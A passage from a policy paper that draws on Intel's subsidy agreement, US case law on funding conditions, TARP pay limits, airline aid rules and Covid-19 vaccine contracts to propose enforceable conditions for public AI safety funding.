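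Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) shows what an agency can do with that freedom. Signing it did not commit the department to pay anything. Before each payment, Intel had to finish a milestone, submit invoices and have an officer certify that it met the conditions. The department could refuse to pay if Intel was in default or was not complying with the programme's requirements. For three of the four groups of projects, Intel also had to share cash flow above a set threshold, up to 75% of the public money it had received and not returned.

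A clause in Intel's agreement that ties together payments for all the company's projects would be especially useful for AI safety. If an Intel subsidiary involved in a project became insolvent, the department would refuse payments for every Intel project until the company had repaid the money for the affected projects and agreed a plan to correct the problem. In the same way, a safety funder could stop payments for all of a developer's sites if the developer failed to test even one model. Intel's agreement also has a clause on specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires, which would address a missing test more directly than a fine.

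This freedom has drawbacks. An agency that signs an other transaction agreement cannot assume the standard grant remedies apply, so it has to write in the ones it wants. The public may also see less of the deal. The published version of Intel's agreement, for example, leaves out the profit-sharing percentages. *Other Transactions Authority*, a 2023 American Bar Association article, describes weak reporting and limited court review. Negotiating each deal separately also brings officials close to the companies they are supposed to discipline. Mazzucato and Rodrik think officials need this closeness to understand an industry, but must remain independent enough to enforce the terms.

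### Conditions that reach beyond the programme

American courts can strike down a condition even if the recipient agreed to it. The general test comes from South Dakota v. Dole (1987), in which the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The spending must serve the general welfare. The condition must be clear in advance and related to the federal interest in the programme, and it must not be coercive or require anything unconstitutional. The Court developed this test for grants to states, but the Office of Management and Budget applies it when defending its proposed grant terms. Clarity is a particular problem for AI safety conditions because safety tests will change during a long contract. An award should therefore state who can update the tests and within what limits.

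Conditions that affect speech face a further limit. Rust v. Sullivan (1991) concerned 1988 regulations for Title X, a federal programme that pays for family planning. They barred funded projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one, and clinics and doctors argued that this violated their freedom of speech. The Court upheld the rules by five votes to four, reasoning that the government had simply chosen which activities to fund. A clinic could still provide abortions or campaign for them with other money if it kept that work separate from the funded project.

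The Court reached the opposite result in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2013). Congress had funded organisations that fought HIV/AIDS abroad, on condition that they did not spend the money on promoting prostitution and that they adopted a policy explicitly opposing it. The organisations challenged only the required policy, and won six to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished between conditions that define what a programme pays for and conditions that use the money to control speech outside it. The required policy was of the second kind, because an organisation could not profess the government's view in its funded work and then contradict it elsewhere.

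Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the government may choose partners who share its aims. The majority admitted that it is sometimes hard to tell whether a condition falls outside a programme, because a government can describe almost any condition as part of it.

Under these rulings, a clause requiring a company to test every model trained on a public machine should be legally safe. The government is setting terms for the use of its own machine, and the company remains free to train other models elsewhere. The clause also regulates the company's conduct without requiring it to profess any belief. In practice, however, a company could avoid the tests by training its most dangerous model on private chips and using the public machine for harmless ones. It could also move a model elsewhere for the last days of training, so the contract would have to define "trained".

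The clause "test every model you make, and publish this statement about AI risk" would close that gap, but it combines two different demands. The testing requirement covers work that the public does not fund, but it mainly regulates conduct rather than speech. In Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold federal money from universities whose law schools restricted military recruiters, because Congress could have required them to admit the recruiters directly. Congress could probably also require safety testing directly, and could then make it a condition of public support through a clear statute. An agency acting without such a statute would have a weaker legal case. A developer might also argue that releasing a model is a form of speech, a question the Court has not settled.

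The required statement would almost certainly fail in court, because people disagree about how dangerous AI is and the clause would force the company to present the government's opinion as its own. The government could publish the statement itself and ask the company only for facts, such as the test results for models trained on the public machine. Courts more readily accept rules that make companies disclose uncontroversial facts about their own products, though the Supreme Court applied this principle narrowly in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018). The contract should also put testing and publication in separate clauses and, like Intel's, include a severability clause, so that the duty to test survives if a court strikes out the duty to publish.

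## Limiting executive pay and the use of the money: bank and airline rescues

A condition that stays within the funded programme is the most likely to survive a court challenge, but a firm can often meet it without changing what it does. The bank and airline rescues combined conditions on the money with conditions on the whole firm. Banks in TARP were asked to lend more and had to limit executive pay. Airlines could spend their payroll grants only on wages and benefits, and also promised not to lay off staff, pay dividends or buy back shares. The TARP pay rules are the best documented of these conditions, because two oversight bodies examined how the Treasury applied them.

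### Three sets of pay rules

The law of 3 October 2008 did not cap salaries. Under the Treasury's first rule for banks, issued on 20 October, its restrictions applied to only five people at each firm: the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three next best-paid executives. SIGTARP (2009) describes four restrictions:

- Incentive pay could not encourage unnecessary and excessive risks.
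- The firm had to recover bonuses if the figures behind them proved materially inaccurate.
- It could not pay a departing executive a "golden parachute", meaning severance worth at least three times a base amount that reflected recent pay.
- It could not deduct more than $500,000 of any executive's pay from its taxable income.

Seitzinger and Pettit (2009) explain in *Executive Compensation Limits in Selected Federal Laws* that other public companies could deduct up to $1 million of an executive's pay and did not have to count commissions or performance pay toward that limit. A bank that paid an executive more than $500,000 could not deduct the excess, so it owed more tax but did not break any rule.

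These restrictions did not stop the bonuses that angered the public that winter. Merrill Lynch paid $3.6 billion in bonuses for 2008, although it lost more than $15 billion in the last quarter. On 4 February 2009 President Obama announced a $500,000 limit on senior executives' annual pay. Anything above that had to be in stock they could not cash in until the firm had repaid the government. Congress passed its own restrictions on bonuses and severance before the Treasury had put this limit into force, and the Treasury then left the limit out of its final scheme.

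The February 2009 amendments banned bonuses for a firm's best-paid employees, and the number of employees covered depended on the size of the rescue. The main exception was restricted stock worth up to a third of an employee's total annual pay, as long as it did not fully vest, or become the employee's to keep, while the firm held TARP money.

| TARP money received | Employees under the bonus ban |
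|---|---|
| Less than $25 million | The best-paid employee |
| $25 million to just under $250 million | At least the five best-paid employees |
| $250 million to just under $500 million | The five senior executives and at least the next ten |
| $500 million or more | The five senior executives and at least the next 20 |

A limit of one third of total pay allows a bonus worth half of everything else the person earns. An executive with a salary of $2 million could receive another $1 million in restricted stock, and a higher salary would raise the permitted bonus. The ban also exempted bonuses that a firm owed under written contracts signed by 11 February 2009.

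The other amendments were stricter than the 2008 rules. Clawback now covered the 25 best-paid employees, and the ban on severance covered payments of any size to the top ten. Shareholders got a nonbinding annual vote on executive pay. A committee of independent directors had to review pay plans at least twice a year, and the chief executive and chief financial officer had to certify that the firm had complied.

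The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Interim Final Rule on TARP Standards for Compensation and Corporate Governance* (2009) put these amendments into effect in June and closed some gaps. Firms now had to use their clawback rights unless doing so would be unreasonable, for instance because it would cost more than it recovered. They could no longer pay the tax that top employees owed on perks or severance. Commissions were exempt from the bonus ban, but the Treasury allowed them only under schemes like those a firm already had in February 2009, so that banks could not rename bonuses as commissions.

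The rules stopped applying to a firm once it repaid the government, even if the Treasury still held warrants. At the peak they covered 767 firms, according to *Executive Compensation Restrictions in the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2011) by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to review TARP. In January 2011, 664 of those firms were still in the programme.

### The Special Master

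The June rule also created the office of the Special Master for TARP Executive Compensation. The first Special Master was Kenneth Feinberg, a mediator who had run the compensation fund for victims of the 11 September attacks. He reviewed pay at the seven firms that had received what the Treasury called exceptional assistance: AIG, Bank of America, Citigroup, General Motors, Chrysler and the two carmakers' finance companies, GMAC (later Ally) and Chrysler Financial.

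Feinberg had to approve the actual pay of the 25 best-paid employees at each firm. For the next 75, he approved only the structure, such as the split between cash and stock. He could reject a proposal and make the firm submit a new one, but packages of up to $500,000 a year passed automatically. The Treasury gave him six principles to apply. For example, pay had to avoid rewarding excessive risk but also keep the firm competitive enough to repay its debt. The Treasury did not specify in the rule which principle should prevail when they conflicted.

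Feinberg turned the principles into a few working rules. Total pay should be around the median for similar jobs at similar firms. Cash salary should not exceed $500,000 without good cause, and most of the rest should be stock. The top 25 could sell the stock they received as salary only in three equal yearly parts, starting two years after the grant. They generally had to stay three years to earn incentive pay, and the firm could release each quarter of it only after repaying another quarter of its TARP money. He also made some firms forbid employees from hedging (buying financial contracts that would protect them if the stock fell).

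The Congressional Oversight Panel reported that pay for the top 25 fell by an average of 54.8% between 2008 and 2009. It fell by 70% at Citigroup, 62% at Bank of America and 58% at AIG. Bank of America had asked for as much as $19 million in salary stock for one employee, but the largest total package Feinberg approved there was $9.9 million. The percentages cover fewer than 25 people at some firms because many had already left. Feinberg set individual pay for 136 of the 175 people on the seven lists.

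Base salaries mostly rose. Outside AIG, cash salaries rose for 101 of 123 employees and fell for 12. Total cash pay still generally fell because the large cash bonuses had gone, but a larger share of it was guaranteed.

Salary stock also allowed firms to pay people millions legally. Congress had limited incentive pay to a third of the total, but not salary, and stock that an employee owned immediately counted as salary, however large the grant. The Treasury's own official used this gap, mainly to move pay out of cash and tie it to the firm's long-term value. The Panel doubted that this always discouraged risk. When a share has fallen close to zero, its owner has little left to lose and could gain a lot from a gamble.

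Feinberg also granted exceptions. SIGTARP's *The Special Master's Determinations for Executive Compensation of Companies Receiving Exceptional Assistance* (2012) counted ten employees with cash salaries above $500,000 in 2009, and 22 in each of the next two years. AIG's new chief executive, Robert Benmosche, got a package of $10.5 million a year, including $3 million in cash. AIG told Feinberg that its shares were practically worthless and asked to pay people in cash. Treasury officials warned him to be careful because AIG owed the government so much money, though he said nobody overruled him. Feinberg was stricter with the AIG unit whose losses had helped cause the rescue. Five of its employees were due retention payments of up to about $4.7 million, which their old contracts protected, so he froze their salaries and gave them no stock.

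Feinberg had much less power over past payments. Congress told the Treasury to review what TARP firms had paid their top 25 employees before the February 2009 law, and to seek refunds of anything contrary to the public interest, but the government could only negotiate for the money. Feinberg looked at 419 firms and found $1.7 billion in payments of the kinds that Congress later restricted. He called these payments disfavoured but asked for no refunds. He judged that they were not contrary to the public interest, because they had been legal at the time and most came from firms that had since repaid TARP.

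### Two verdicts on the pay reviews

The Panel's five members unanimously adopted a report that credited Feinberg with significant changes at the firms he supervised. Their main complaint was that he had not published the comparison firms behind his medians or explained how he weighed one principle against another, so no outsider could repeat his reasoning. This undermined his hope that other companies would copy his approach. The Panel was more critical of the Treasury office that oversaw the other 760 firms, because the office had published no documents about its work.

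SIGTARP was harsher, concluding in its 2012 report that Feinberg could not effectively rein in excessive pay because his most important goal was to get the firms to repay. The firms knew this and warned him that key people would leave if he cut too deeply. Between 2009 and 2011 his office approved packages worth $5 million or more for 49 people.

The criticism grew sharper under Patricia Geoghegan, who succeeded Feinberg in September 2010. By 2012 only AIG, General Motors and Ally remained under review. SIGTARP's *Treasury Continues Approving Excessive Pay for Top Executives at Bailed-Out Companies* (2013) found that Treasury approved raises for all 18 employees the firms requested them for that year, worth $6.2 million in total. One went to an employee of an Ally subsidiary a few weeks before the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy. About 63% of the pay packages were above the median for comparable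 jobs. SIGTARP also complained that the written reasons for exceptions largely repeated what the firms had said.

The Treasury rejected these findings. Its *Treasury Response to SIGTARP Draft Audit Report* (2013) said that the office had limited excessive pay and met its duties under the rule. According to the trade publication DS News, the Treasury pointed out that average pay was at the 48th percentile of comparable jobs at AIG and the 50th at General Motors. Both sides' figures can be right, because a few low packages can bring a firm's average down to the median while most of its executives earn more. Geoghegan had also deliberately set pay at Ally between the 50th and 75th percentiles. The Treasury had frozen the pay of all three companies' chief executives, the Los Angeles Times reported in *AIG, Ally and GM CEO pay frozen at 2011 levels* (2012).

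The two oversight bodies disagree less than their tone suggests. The Panel mostly compared 2009 with 2008, a period when pay fell steeply, while SIGTARP tracked how the office applied its limits afterwards. In 2009, ten of the 136 employees with individual reviews had cash salaries above $500,000, or about 7%. In 2012, 23 of 69 did, or a third. The mix of firms had changed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but exceptions had clearly become common. The Treasury weakened the limit without repealing it, by repeatedly finding good cause for exceptions.

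The Treasury agreed to none of the 2013 recommendations. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Fact Sheets for Determination Letters* lists pay decisions until June 2014, and SIGTARP (2014) was still criticising them that September.

### Effects on pay, turnover and bank performance

Outside the seven firms, the rules changed the form of pay more than its level. In a *New York Times* survey that the Panel cites, the median pay of 12 chief executives at TARP recipients fell by 34% in 2009, while their median cash pay rose by 20%. Wells Fargo, which Feinberg did not supervise, more than doubled its chief executive's total pay and raised his base salary by $4.7 million.

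Much of the change in executive pay did not outlast the rules. After repaying, Bank of America stopped using salary stock and raised cash salaries for several executives. Goldman Sachs increased its chief executive's base salary from $600,000 to $2 million for 2011. Citigroup was a partial exception, since it chose to keep paying its top employees in salary stock in 2010. *TARP and Executive Compensation Restrictions* (Congressional Oversight Panel, 2010) records a hearing at which panel member Damon Silvers cited a press report that total pay at six of the largest recipients was higher in 2009 and 2010 than in 2007. But that total covers all employees, and mergers had made some of these banks much larger.

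Some firms also found ways around the rules. A study by the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, found that at least three recipients paid golden parachutes despite the ban. One described its payment to a departing chief operating officer as compensation for not joining a competitor.

There is little evidence on whether pay limits drove executives away. Several large firms told SIGTARP in 2009 that they had already lost executives because of the restrictions, but they had an obvious interest in saying so. At the seven firms under review, 40 of the 175 top employees left between January 2009 and Feinberg's first decisions in October. Another 17 left before the firms submitted their proposals for 2010. Feinberg pointed out that about 84% of the employees covered by his 2009 decisions were still there when he made his next round of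 decisions. The Panel replied that only five months had passed and that a weak job market might have kept people in place. Nobody published turnover at similar firms without pay limits, so these numbers don't show whether the limits caused the departures.

Losing their chief executives may even have helped some banks. *Stockholder Wealth Maximization during the Troubled Asset Relief Program Period* (Junarsin, Pelawi and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2018 study by Nwaeze and colleagues, which found that TARP banks whose chief executives resigned performed significantly better afterwards, especially in the following year. Banks that kept their chief executives significantly increased those executives' pensions, which suggests they were replacing some of the lost pay in a form the rules did not restrict. A 2020 study by Vega and colleagues found that firms paying above the Treasury's limit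 outperformed those that did not, which seems to support higher pay.

Junarsin and colleagues measured how the shares of 84 listed companies that had each received at least $50 million moved around ten announcements about the pay rules in 2009. Returns were significantly negative around the first three announcements and positive around six of the later ones, when the rules had become stricter and more detailed. They infer that investors came to expect better governance without a loss of talent. They also found that increases in executive pay were associated with falls in the firm's value, less strongly at firms that had repaid the money.

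These results conflict on whether generous pay helped, and none of the designs rules out other explanations. Healthy banks could afford both higher pay and the extra tax on it, so their better performance may not be due to the pay. Banks that lose a chief executive after a terrible year may also recover no matter who takes over. Share prices in 2009 moved with news about the whole financial system, which is hard to separate from news about pay. Still, the studies give little support to the prediction that pay limits would cripple the banks.

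### Why "use the money to lend" was hard to enforce

The pay rules applied no matter which account a bank used to pay its executives, but the lending condition was far looser. In the standard TARP contract, each bank agreed to expand the flow of credit to American consumers and businesses, but the promise was in the introductory recitals and came with no amount, deadline or penalty. At first, the Treasury also did not require banks to report how they used the money. Officials argued that money is fungible, meaning that one dollar can replace any other, so a bank could not say which loan came from which dollar.

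Suppose a bank has $100 million of its own and plans to lend all of it to local businesses. The government adds another $100 million, which the bank may use only for lending. The bank lends the government's money to those businesses and pays its own $100 million to its shareholders. An auditor could trace every public dollar to a borrower and find no breach. But total lending is still $100 million, and the public has in effect paid for the dividend.

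A restriction on how a firm uses aid changes its behaviour only if the aid is larger than what the firm would have spent on the same purpose anyway. If a bank that had planned to lend $30 million receives $100 million on the condition that it lend all of it, it must lend $70 million more than it planned. It would not have to lend any more if it had already planned to lend at least $100 million. The government cannot observe the bank's plans, and the bank has a good reason to understate how much it would have lent.

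A ban on dividends would stop the payout in this example, but the bank could still keep its $100 million in cash. Only a requirement to lend $200 million in total would guarantee the extra loans. In a recession, that might mean lending to people who could not repay. TARP's designers wanted the same money to increase lending and make banks financially stronger, which helps to explain why they never set a lending target. They did restrict payouts by requiring banks, for three years, to get the Treasury's consent before increasing dividends or buying back shares.

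In February 2009 SIGTARP wrote to 364 recipients and asked what they had done with the money. Most said they did not track it separately, but more than 80% said it had supported lending or helped them avoid cutting it, and more than 40% said they had kept some as a cushion against losses. Self-reported answers cannot show what a bank would have done without the money, but these showed that asking was worthwhile even though money is fungible. The Treasury had also begun publishing monthly figures on lending by the largest recipients, and in 2010 it started an annual survey of how banks used the capital. The lending figures are more informative because they cover the whole bank.

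Even total lending can be misleading. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura, 2014) compared banks approved for TARP money with other applicants, using banks' political connections to help separate the effect of the money from the Treasury's choice of banks. Approved banks did not lend significantly more, but they shifted towards riskier borrowers and securities. Most of the shift was within broad asset classes that regulators treated as equally risky, so the banks' official capital ratios improved while their risk of default rose.

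Lei Li's *TARP Funds Distribution and Bank Loan Supply* (2013) reaches a more favourable conclusion, estimating that about a third of the capital supported new loans while the rest strengthened balance sheets. It also finds little evidence that loan quality suffered. The two studies correct for the selection of banks in different ways, and Li's result comes largely from banks that started with less capital. In both studies, most of the public money did not become additional lending.

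### What the airlines promised

Congress also required airlines to spend the payroll grants only on wages, salaries and benefits. An airline that still flew would have paid some of its staff anyway, so this restriction alone might have left it with more of its own cash to give to shareholders. The bans on dividends, buybacks, forced layoffs and cuts in pay rates therefore applied to the whole company, whichever money it used, and the buyback ban also covered its affiliates.

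A formula limited executive pay. Anyone who had earned more than $425,000 in 2019 could not earn more than their 2019 total in any 12 months. Those who had earned more than $3 million could receive at most $3 million plus half of the excess, so an executive who had earned $9 million could get up to $6 million. Severance could not exceed twice the 2019 total. The formula was crude, and its baseline was a very good year for airlines. But officials did not have to negotiate individual packages, so it had no equivalent of the good-cause exception that weakened the limits at AIG and Ally.

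Each round of grants came with its own end dates.

| Law | No forced layoffs or cuts in pay rates until | No dividends or buybacks until | Limits on executive pay until |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARES Act, March 2020 | 30 September 2020 | 30 September 2021 | 24 March 2022 |
| Relief law of December 2020 | 31 March 2021 | 31 March 2022 | 1 October 2022 |
| American Rescue Plan Act, March 2021 | 30 September 2021, or later if the grant lasted longer | 30 September 2022 | 1 April 2023 |

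These dates were fixed, so an airline could not escape the limits by repaying early, as banks had done under TARP. The ban on buybacks therefore still applied after passengers returned, when airlines might have wanted to reward shareholders.

The protection for workers expired first. On 1 October 2020, the day after the first ban on layoffs ended, American Airlines began putting about 19,000 employees on unpaid leave and United about 13,000. Air travel was still far below normal, so the ban's end date had little to do with the problem it was meant to solve. The airlines brought these employees back only when Congress funded another round of aid in December, on condition that they did so.

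Airlines had also found lawful ways to reduce their workforces while the ban was in force. They offered early retirement, cash for leaving and long periods of voluntary leave. By late August 2020, about 12,500 American employees had left voluntarily and another 11,000 had agreed to be on leave in October. Roughly 17,000 people left Delta through such offers. Some airlines, including Delta, also cut employees' hours, which was lawful because the law protected rates of pay but not total pay.

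Whether this was a failure depends on the condition's purpose. The ban protected workers, because employees who choose a severance package are better off than those who lose their jobs without one, but it did less to keep airlines ready for the recovery. When passengers came back in the summer of 2021, several airlines were short of staff and cancelled flights.

The separate airline loans had a stricter employment rule. Borrowers could not let their workforce fall more than 10% below its March 2020 level, even through voluntary departures. But this rule also expired on 30 September 2020, and the Treasury closed most of the large loans only in the last days of that month.

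### Binding conduct instead of labelled dollars

A funder should set conditions on what a company does, regardless of which money the company uses to do it. Suppose an AI developer already spends $200 million a year on safety testing, and a government gives it $50 million for that purpose. The company can charge a quarter of its existing tests to the grant, spend the $50 million it saves on training larger models, and do no more testing than before. If the contract instead requires the company to test every model above a stated size before release, the company cannot avoid the requirement by moving money between accounts.

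Such a rule is also easier to check, because an inspector only has to establish whether the company ran the test before the release, without estimating what it would have spent otherwise. This works best for actions a firm either takes or doesn't take, such as buying back shares or releasing a model. Requirements to do more of something, such as lending or research, still need a baseline. Earmarking the money can be enough when the recipient would not otherwise have done the work at all, as with a university group that has never had a budget for testing.

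A condition's wording has to cover the result the funder cares about. Airlines could cut workers' total pay because the law protected only rates of pay, and executives at TARP firms could receive large stock grants because Congress had limited bonuses but not salaries. Similarly, if a testing rule covers only "new models", a developer could avoid it by releasing a much more capable system as an update. The contract should base the testing requirement on what the system can do or how much computing power went into it, and should also cover subsidiaries and partners that release the model for the company.

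The end date of a condition matters just as much. TARP's pay rules ended when a bank repaid, and the airlines' ban on layoffs ended on a date Congress had chosen months earlier. A model can remain dangerous long after its developer has spent or repaid the public money. The duty to monitor it and report serious incidents should therefore last as long as the developer makes the model available.

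## Securing delivery, prices and disclosure: the Covid-19 vaccine contracts

Governments mostly asked the banks and airlines they rescued not to do certain things, such as pay bonuses or lay off staff. In the vaccine contracts of 2020, governments wanted firms to produce vaccines, and when they signed, nobody knew whether the vaccines would work, how many doses a factory could make or what they would cost. AI safety requirements share this difficulty, because a contract signed today has to cover models that do not exist yet.

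### How an advance purchase works

An advance purchase agreement is an order for a product still in development. Its main use is to get factories built early. Suppose a vaccine has a 30% chance of working and a production line for it costs €100 million. If the vaccine works, the line will earn €200 million more than it costs to run. The expected earnings are only €60 million, so the company will wait for the trial results before building. If a government pays half the building cost and agrees not to ask for it back, the company risks €50 million for expected earnings of €60 million, and it can build at once. The government will probably get nothing for its money, but if the vaccine works, people get it months sooner.

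Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme, used several versions of this bargain. Pfizer paid for its own development, and in July 2020 the government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, due only once the company delivered an authorised vaccine. AstraZeneca got money much earlier. A preliminary agreement of May 2020 with BARDA (2020), the US agency that funds emergency medicines, let the company start work with up to $413.2 million before final terms were settled. The two sides had 75 days to agree those terms, after which the agency expected to add up to $786.8 million. This let work start quickly while the agency held back about two-thirds of the money during negotiations.

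The EU signed a contract with AstraZeneca on 27 August 2020. Under the European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020), the company would build capacity for 300 million doses and supply them at no profit and no loss, and the Commission could order 100 million more. The estimated cost was €870 million, or €2.90 a dose. The Commission agreed to pay €336 million of this up front, two-thirds of it within five working days and the rest after AstraZeneca reported its progress and showed how it had used the first instalment. The Commission could also see all the trial and manufacturing data, and audit production costs until five years after the contract ended.

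The Commission got almost no rights in the vaccine itself. AstraZeneca owned all the intellectual property from the work, and the Commission could obtain a licence only if the company abandoned development. Member states also agreed to cover most of the company's losses if people sued over harm from the vaccine.

AstraZeneca agreed to supply the UK with 100 million doses on a priority basis, also without profit. *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Mene Pangalos* (Pangalos, 2025), by AstraZeneca's former head of research, gives the company's account of the deal to the UK's Covid-19 inquiry. The government paid in advance and accepted liability for certain claims, without which AstraZeneca would not have supplied the vaccine. British officials also sat, without a vote, on the committees that ran the project with the University of Oxford, whose scientists had invented the vaccine. The two sides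 agreed terms in May and signed the contract on 28 August, one day after the EU signed its own.

### The EU's dispute with AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca promised the EU only its "best reasonable efforts" to make and deliver 300 million doses on an approximate schedule. The contract defined these as the efforts that a company of similar size and resources would make, considering the urgent need for a vaccine and the vaccine's safety and efficacy.

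There was good reason for this caution. In April 2020 Oxford had estimated that each litre of vaccine substance would yield 5,000 to 8,000 doses. According to Pangalos, data from May to August pointed to only 1,900 to 2,500, and several factories later did much worse. The British contract was also flexible, without the usual penalties for late delivery. But AstraZeneca had received much of the bad news about yields by the time it signed with the EU, and the delivery schedule was still very ambitious.

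Under that schedule, AstraZeneca was to deliver 120 million doses by the end of March 2021 and all 300 million by the end of June. In January it announced that it would fall short. It delivered about 30 million doses by the end of March and 99.5 million by the end of June, a third of the total. The Commission opened a formal dispute procedure on 19 March and went to court in Brussels in April. It asked for an emergency order to deliver doses and, in a separate case, for a ruling that the company had broken the contract.

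AstraZeneca replied that it had fully complied because the contract obliged it only to try. The BBC's *Covid vaccine* reported that the company blamed production problems at a plant in Belgium. Belgian law, which governed the contract, distinguishes a promise to achieve a result from a promise to make an effort. When a seller has promised only effort, missing doses do not prove a breach, and the buyer must show that the seller tried less hard than a reasonable company would have.

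On 18 June the judge accepted that AstraZeneca had promised only effort, but found that it had not made enough. The company had reserved a British factory, Oxford Biomedica, for the UK, although the EU contract named it as a supplier and its yield was about twice that of the other plants. The judge reasoned that a diligent company would not have withheld its best site from the EU during such a shortage. AstraZeneca had also warranted that it had no other obligation that would interfere with the contract, but its promise to serve Britain first did interfere. This summary relies on the European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021), which is one party's account, but The Irish Times' *Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccines to EU* quotes the same central finding from the judgment.

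The judge's order was mild compared with what the Commission had requested. The Commission had wanted 90 million doses by the end of June and, according to DW, a penalty of €10 per missing dose for every day of delay. The judge ordered 50 million doses by 27 September, in three instalments, with a one-time penalty of €10 for each dose missing at a deadline. That penalty was more than three times the price the EU expected to pay per dose, but AstraZeneca had already delivered over 40 million of the 50 million. Cyprus Mail (2021) reported on the day of the ruling that each side claimed to have won. AstraZeneca delivered the remaining doses by the end of June and paid no penalty.

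They settled in September. The new terms, set out in the European Commission's *Questions and Answers*, replaced the promise of effort with a firm commitment to deliver.

| | Contract, August 2020 | Court order, June 2021 | Settlement, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 300 million by June 2021 (estimate) | 50 million by 27 September | The remaining 200 million by March 2022 |
| Duty | Best reasonable efforts | Deliver by three fixed dates | Firm commitment for each quarter |
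| If late | Buyer may suspend payment after a firm delivery date | €10 per missing dose, up to €500 million | Price cut of 10% to 40%, subject to a cap |

The largest price cut would be worth €1.16 on a €2.90 dose, far less than the court's penalty. The change in the burden of proof probably mattered more. Under the original contract, the EU had to prove that AstraZeneca had not made enough effort, whereas now the company could avoid the price cut only by proving that a delay was beyond its reasonable control. AstraZeneca would also send member states weekly and monthly delivery schedules, and could use any factory that the EU's medicines regulator had approved.

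These better terms came too late to help the EU much. It had needed the doses in early 2021, and by the end of August 70% of its adults were fully vaccinated, largely with other vaccines. AstraZeneca paid no penalties over the vague wording, but it spent months in a public fight over a vaccine it was selling at cost, and a judge found that it had deliberately broken its contract. The EU did not use its option to buy another 100 million doses.

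Stricter wording would not have raised factory yields. If the Commission had insisted on penalties in August 2020, AstraZeneca might have refused to sign or promised far fewer doses. A smaller promise would still have been useful, because the Commission would have known to order more from other companies while there was still time. Britain also had flexible terms and had to wait. According to Mazzucato and Rodrik, the plan was for 30 million doses by September 2020, but the first British patient outside a trial got the vaccine in January 2021. Flexibility hurt Britain less because it was ahead of the EU in the queue.

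### The promise not to profit

Oxford University wanted any successful vaccine to reach people everywhere. AstraZeneca agreed, in the licence it signed with Oxford in May 2020, to sell the vaccine at no profit to all countries during the pandemic and to low-income countries afterwards. Mazzucato and Rodrik treat this as a concession in return for Britain's advance order. Pangalos traces it to the talks with Oxford, and says the British contract set its no-profit price in accordance with the licence. If Pangalos is right, much of the credit belongs to Oxford, which owned the invention and could choose its commercial partner.

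The promise depended on what counted as the pandemic and what counted as cost. MSF (2022), the medical charity Doctors Without Borders, pointed out that the published licence contains no readable definition of either. Other contracts give some idea of how the pandemic was defined. According to The Hill's *AstraZeneca's no-profit pledge for vaccine has expiration date*, AstraZeneca's agreement with Fiocruz, a public health institute in Brazil, ended the "Pandemic Period" on 1 July 2021 unless the company considered in good faith that the pandemic was not over. The EU contract used the same date and also left the judgment to AstraZeneca, though only for doses beyond the first 400 million.

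The date did not worry Fiocruz, which said in *Covid-19 Vaccine* that it expected to be making the vaccine by then without buying anything more from the company. It added that $3.16 a dose was one of the lowest prices available. A country that had to keep buying from the company was in a weaker position.

AstraZeneca let the July date pass without declaring the pandemic over. On 12 November 2021 it announced that it would start taking a modest profit on new orders. Fortune (2021) reported that low-income countries would still pay cost price. AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said the virus was becoming endemic. Oxfam (2021) accused the company of breaking its promise when 98% of people in the poorest countries were not yet fully vaccinated. The World Health Organization did not end its global health emergency until May 2023. If the contracts had tied the no-profit price to that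 emergency, it would have lasted almost 18 months longer.

It is harder to tell whether the earlier price was cost price. Transparency International's *For Whose Benefit?* (2021) found that AstraZeneca's vaccine averaged $6.26 a dose in contracts with high-income countries and $7.81 in contracts with upper-middle-income ones. These averages do not prove that anyone made a profit, because costs differed between factories. But the EU contract's definition of cost included a share of overheads and of idle capacity, and those amounts depend heavily on accounting choices, though the EU could send auditors. The MSF Access Campaign called the pledge an empty promise unless AstraZeneca published data to support it, and complained that the agreements would let the company charge as much as 20% in profit.

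Even so, the pledge did a lot of good by keeping the price low for a vaccine that most of the world used. The vaccine brought in about $1 billion in the third quarter of 2021, compared with $13 billion for Pfizer's and $5 billion for Moderna's, according to CPHI Online. Soriot said the company's later margin would be below 20%, on a cost of about $5 a dose (Gosling, 2021). AstraZeneca kept the no-profit price for four months longer than the July date required. But the contracts left that decision to the company's goodwill, and a different chief executive could have ended the no-profit price in the summer.

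### Rights in inventions that the public paid for

American law gives the government a standard set of rights when it funds research. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a company or university that makes an invention with federal research money can own the patent. In return, it must report the invention to the funding agency and state in the patent that the government supported the work. The government gets a free licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf.

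The agency also gets what are known as march-in rights. It can make the owner license the invention to another company, or grant the licence itself, in four situations:

- the owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into practical application;
- health or safety needs are going unmet;
- the owner is not meeting legal requirements for public use;
- the owner or its licensee has broken a promise to manufacture in the United States.

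The Act defines practical application to include making the benefits available to the public "on reasonable terms". Campaigners read those words as covering price.

These rights cover only "subject inventions", which *Life Sciences Contracting 101* (Evans, 2024) defines as inventions that someone conceived, or first made work, while carrying out the funded agreement. The government does not get these rights to older technology that a company brings to a project.

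Agencies can negotiate these rights away if they use other transactions, which are flexible agreements outside the standard rules. Knowledge Ecology International (2020), a campaign group on drug prices and patents, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain four such agreements for Covid-19 products, three with BARDA and one with the Defense Department. It found that they limited or removed both the march-in rights and the free licence. According to Axios' *Federal government weakened its march-in rights for coronavirus drugs* (2020), some companies had the words "on reasonable terms" removed from the definition of practical application, and the agreements dropped or narrowed other grounds for marching in. In other cases outsiders cannot tell what the government gave up. The group's *$1.3 Billion Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine Development Contract Contains Broad Redactions* reports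 that the terms on invention rights were blacked out in the copy it received.

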